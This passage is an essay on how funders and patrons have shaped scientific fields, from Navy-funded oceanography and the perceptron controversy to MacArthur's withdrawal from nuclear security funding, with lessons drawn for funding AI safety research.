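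Historians have also checked what the supposedly diverted physicists worked on. Forman's best examples come from quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) draws on the papers of physicists in that field and a neighbouring one, and finds that those who built military devices were working on fundamental questions at the same time. Military aims could also create new basic science. Physics Today's *Cold War science* reports Benjamin Wilson's argument that the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in matter. It also notes that half of the research money from the Office of Naval Research went to nonmilitary work.

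These findings rule out the crudest version of Forman's claim, that fundamental physics withered, but they don't show that the balance of research within physics stayed the same. Physicists who did both military and fundamental research still had less time for the fundamental work, and students who trained on military projects learned the skills those projects needed.

Kevles's objection is easier to answer for oceanography than for physics, because Naomi Oreskes can point to particular things that people failed to learn. In *Science on a Mission* (2021) she describes how the US Navy, which had to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones, paid oceanographers to study how sound travels through water, how deep currents move and what the seabed looks like. They learned a great deal, but the Navy kept its best maps of the seabed secret, which Oreskes argues delayed the acceptance of continental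 drift. Comparatively few oceanographers studied the sea as a habitat for animals. In the 1990s a group led from the Scripps Institution in California planned to measure the warming of the oceans by sending loud, low-pitched sounds across them. When the public asked what the noise would do to whales, the scientists could not say, despite decades of research on underwater sound.

A defender of the Navy can reply that there would have been far less oceanography of every kind without its money. The Navy paid for *Alvin*, the small research submarine from which scientists discovered animals clustered around hot springs on the seabed in 1977. The discovery was unplanned and greatly surprised marine biologists.

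Naval officials would probably have passed the agreement test easily, since they all wanted to know about submarines. Their funding was also responsive, because the research changed as Soviet submarines did, and it matched the Navy's own estimate of what mattered. It fails only by the standards of someone with other aims, such as a marine biologist or a climate scientist. A patron can therefore be competent, consistent and quick to learn and still leave a large gap in the research. AI companies leave this kind of gap when they neglect safety problems that bring them no commercial benefit.

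### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

The same military agencies also paid for early AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, used Navy money to develop the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that perceptrons have severe limits. The standard illustration is a perceptron that should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. It must fire for either input alone, so each input's weight must exceed the firing threshold t (w₁ > t and w₂ > t). It must not fire when both are off, so t cannot be negative. Together these conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so any choice of weights that meets them also makes the perceptron fire when both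 inputs are on.

A network with a middle layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One middle unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output fires only when the first unit is active and the second is not. Researchers knew this in 1969 but had no good way to train the middle layer, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding more layers would be fruitless. Support for neural networks then dwindled for more than a decade.

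The sociologist Mikel Olazaran disputes the usual account that a mathematical proof ended neural network research. He argues that researchers could have interpreted the theorems in several ways, and that the prevailing interpretation, that they had to abandon neural networks, owed much to the growing authority of symbolic AI. Symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules, had its own laboratories and funding system. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes a Navy research official, Marvin Denicoff, on how much more the Defense Department's research agency spent on symbolic AI than the Navy spent on Rosenblatt. The agency had been funding large symbolic AI laboratories since the early 1960s, so the imbalance predated the proof. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the history of the controversy to match.

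There is good reason to doubt that funders delayed modern AI by forty years. As a commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong post, argues, useful networks would have needed far more silicon than anyone could afford. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would have fallen by a factor of about three million between 1969 and 2012, when a neural network running on graphics chips clearly beat other methods at recognising photographs. A network that took a week to train in 2012 would have needed some 57,000 years on equally expensive equipment in 1969.

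With more money, researchers might have had backpropagation sooner. Paul Werbos described how to use it to train neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it became widely known only in 1986. Twelve years is therefore a more reasonable guess than forty for how long the neglect delayed the field.

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI. In his 1973 report, he concluded that attempts to build general-purpose robots had achieved little. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion" of possibilities. A program that considers 30 possible moves at each step has 900 sequences to examine after two steps and 729 million after six. The council printed his report with comments from other researchers, some of whom strongly disagreed. Britain then cut AI funding, and research shrank to a few universities. People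 often tell this story alongside that of neural networks, but Lighthill mainly criticized robotics and symbolic AI and was kinder to computer models of the brain, so his report does little to explain what happened to neural network research.

Lighthill was responding to evidence. Researchers had failed to deliver on bold promises, and his diagnosis of their search methods was sound. But in 1973 neural networks had even less to show than symbolic AI, so a funder who followed results would have cut them first. A funder can therefore pass the responsiveness test and still abandon the approach that eventually succeeds. Supporting a dozen people on an unpopular method would have cost little and reduced that risk, and Zollman's models of scientific communities support a similar policy.

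### A funder leaves nuclear security

The decline of neural networks began with a judgement about the research, whereas the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, left the nuclear field after a judgement about its own programme. The foundation had funded work on international security since 1984. In early 2021 it announced that it would stop its nuclear funding in 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The foundation estimated that it was providing about 45% of the philanthropic money for civil-society groups working on nuclear issues. Its *Nuclear Challenges* puts its spending at $100 million between 2015 and 2020, on top of $460 million over the previous three decades.

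The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains why the foundation was ending its nuclear programme. The programme was a "Big Bet", which the foundation always limits in time, and a review had concluded that it would not reach its ambitious goals by the deadline. The foundation did not argue that the danger had passed. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, objected that it was leaving at a bad time, with Washington's relations with Moscow and Beijing strained and four pairs of nuclear-armed rivals to worry about. He was soon proved right when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and made nuclear threats. A year later, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

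Other donors filled part of the gap. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected the field to be short of about $5 million a year after 2023, even with newcomers such as Longview Philanthropy. MacArthur had spent about $17 million a year up to 2020 and $10 million a year in its last three years. If Toma measured the shortfall against either figure, she expected other donors to replace at least half of the money.

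The groups were alarmed. Tierney (2021), in *'A big blow'*, appealed to supporters of an arms control centre that had worked with MacArthur for more than twenty years. The field was also shrinking for other reasons. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists totals of $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021, two years before MacArthur finished. The underlying fall was probably less steep than two-thirds, because a few large grants can inflate a single year's total and the 2016 total was only $45.9 million.

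In its review, MacArthur responded to evidence about its progress towards its own goals, which doesn't settle whether the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Suppose a foundation hopes to halve the risk of nuclear war and reduces it by 5%. The programme has fallen far short of its goal, but it may still be the best thing the foundation has ever funded. Still, little visible progress after $560 million is some evidence that a problem is hard to make headway on, and nobody can say how much risk MacArthur's grants removed. Longview entered the field as MacArthur was leaving, so well-informed funders drew opposite conclusions about the same problem.

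The MacArthur Foundation handled its departure from nuclear funding well. It gave nearly three years' notice and spent $30 million on final grants. FTX's grantees had no such warning. But notice does not replace lost funds, and AI safety depends on Coefficient Giving even more than nuclear groups depended on MacArthur.

### Lessons a funder drew from history

Open Philanthropy studied such histories before making most of its own large grants to AI safety. In 2017 it published case studies of young fields by Luke Muehlhauser, then a member of its staff. Muehlhauser (2017) looked especially for cases in which philanthropists had set out to grow a field, such as American geriatrics and the conservative legal movement. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of his findings, philanthropists have tried most of the obvious methods, including workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and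 requests for proposals, and these often work.

The two best-known failures in the collection are cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom with microscopic machines. Advocates of both wrote for the public before they had much laboratory work to show. Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* made cryonics famous in the 1960s, and Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* did the same for nanotechnology in 1986. In Muehlhauser's account, the publicity irritated the scientists whose approval the new fields most needed, because they saw unproven ideas getting more attention than their own work. Some also wrongly suspected that the newcomers were getting research money.

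According to a history by a cryonicist, which may well be biased, specialists in freezing living tissue called cryonicists frauds, changed the rules of their professional societies to keep them out, and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology", but the funding went to other people's research. The American government has spent billions of dollars on its National Nanotechnology Initiative since launching it in 2000, almost all of it on chemistry and materials science at very small scales. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued publicly that the machines Drexler proposed could not work.

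A simpler explanation for both failures is that the established scientists were right. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built Drexler's machines, and polite founders would have had the same trouble producing results. Ned Seeman's career suggests that results matter more than publicity. He began trying to build structures out of DNA in the early 1980s and worked on it for about twenty years with few imitators. Many other groups joined him in the early 2000s, once the techniques could produce impressive objects.

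AI safety began more like cryonics than like Seeman's laboratory, since MIRI spent its early years on writing and talks. Yet the leading AI conferences now accept more than a thousand safety papers a year. Field-building surely helped, but unlike cryonics, AI safety also benefited when the technology its researchers worried about arrived and anyone could test it.

Muehlhauser's explanation of the two failures needs some caution, since he listed them among the cases he had investigated less thoroughly. If he is right, cryobiologists would have passed the agreement test partly by shutting out people who disagreed. A funder who consulted only cryobiologists about cryonics could not have told how much of their opinion came from evidence rather than annoyance.

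### Whether science could have gone otherwise

Sinsheimer believed that molecular biology would have developed with or without Rockefeller's social aims, while Kay's account suggests that a patron with other aims might have promoted a different biology. Philosophers call the two general positions inevitabilism and contingentism. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, Hacking asks whether, if our results are correct, other people who successfully investigated roughly the same subject would get results that contain or imply ours. Inevitabilists think they would, and contingentists think that a different but equally successful science was possible.

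*Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* separates the question of whether a science with theories unlike ours could succeed from the question of whether our own history could have turned out differently. An alien science might succeed with such theories even if humans, given their past, could never have arrived at them.

Funders mostly affect which questions people ask and when, so their influence could be arbitrary even if every correct answer is inevitable. Hacking's question about contingency assumes that both groups investigate the same subject. Any two competent teams that work out the structure of DNA will find a double helix, but there is no guarantee that anyone will fund the work. In AI safety, timing alone could matter a great deal, because a sure way to detect deceptive models would be worth much less if it came five years after the models.

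The usual evidence that a discovery was inevitable is that several people made it independently. *Measure for Measure* describes the intuition that such a discovery seems almost to force itself on them. For example, several researchers separately worked out backpropagation, the method for training neural networks, between the 1960s and the 1980s. But this can happen only where several people are already working on a problem. Suppose four groups each have an independent 50% chance of solving one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 94%, and if a funder that supports two of them withdraws, it is still 75%. If the funder supports the only group, withdrawing lowers the chance from 50% to zero. By this reasoning, a single patron has the most influence over whether a discovery is made in fields like agent foundations or digital minds, which have few researchers and few donors.

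Like the three AI safety areas discussed earlier, these historical cases can't show how often patrons have this much influence, because historians and philanthropists choose them for being dramatic. Weaver's colleague Alan Gregg spent Rockefeller money on psychiatry in the same years, under the same trustees and with equally high hopes, but funders seldom cite his programme as a model. If 100 foundations each back a new field, and five of the fields flourish for reasons unrelated to the money, histories of those five will make patrons look far-sighted. Accounts of neglect are similarly biased, because people look for a gap only after it has caused trouble. Oceanographers' ignorance about whales and noise became a famous example when a climate experiment ran into it, and other gaps may exist that nobody has had reason to notice.

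Historians usually can't see what a field would have learned from research that funders neglected, but sometimes another patron supported part of that research. Kunihiko Fukushima studied neural networks at the Japanese public broadcaster NHK during the years when American funders had mostly lost interest in them. In 1980 he published a design for recognising visual patterns, and the network that succeeded in 2012 descends from it.
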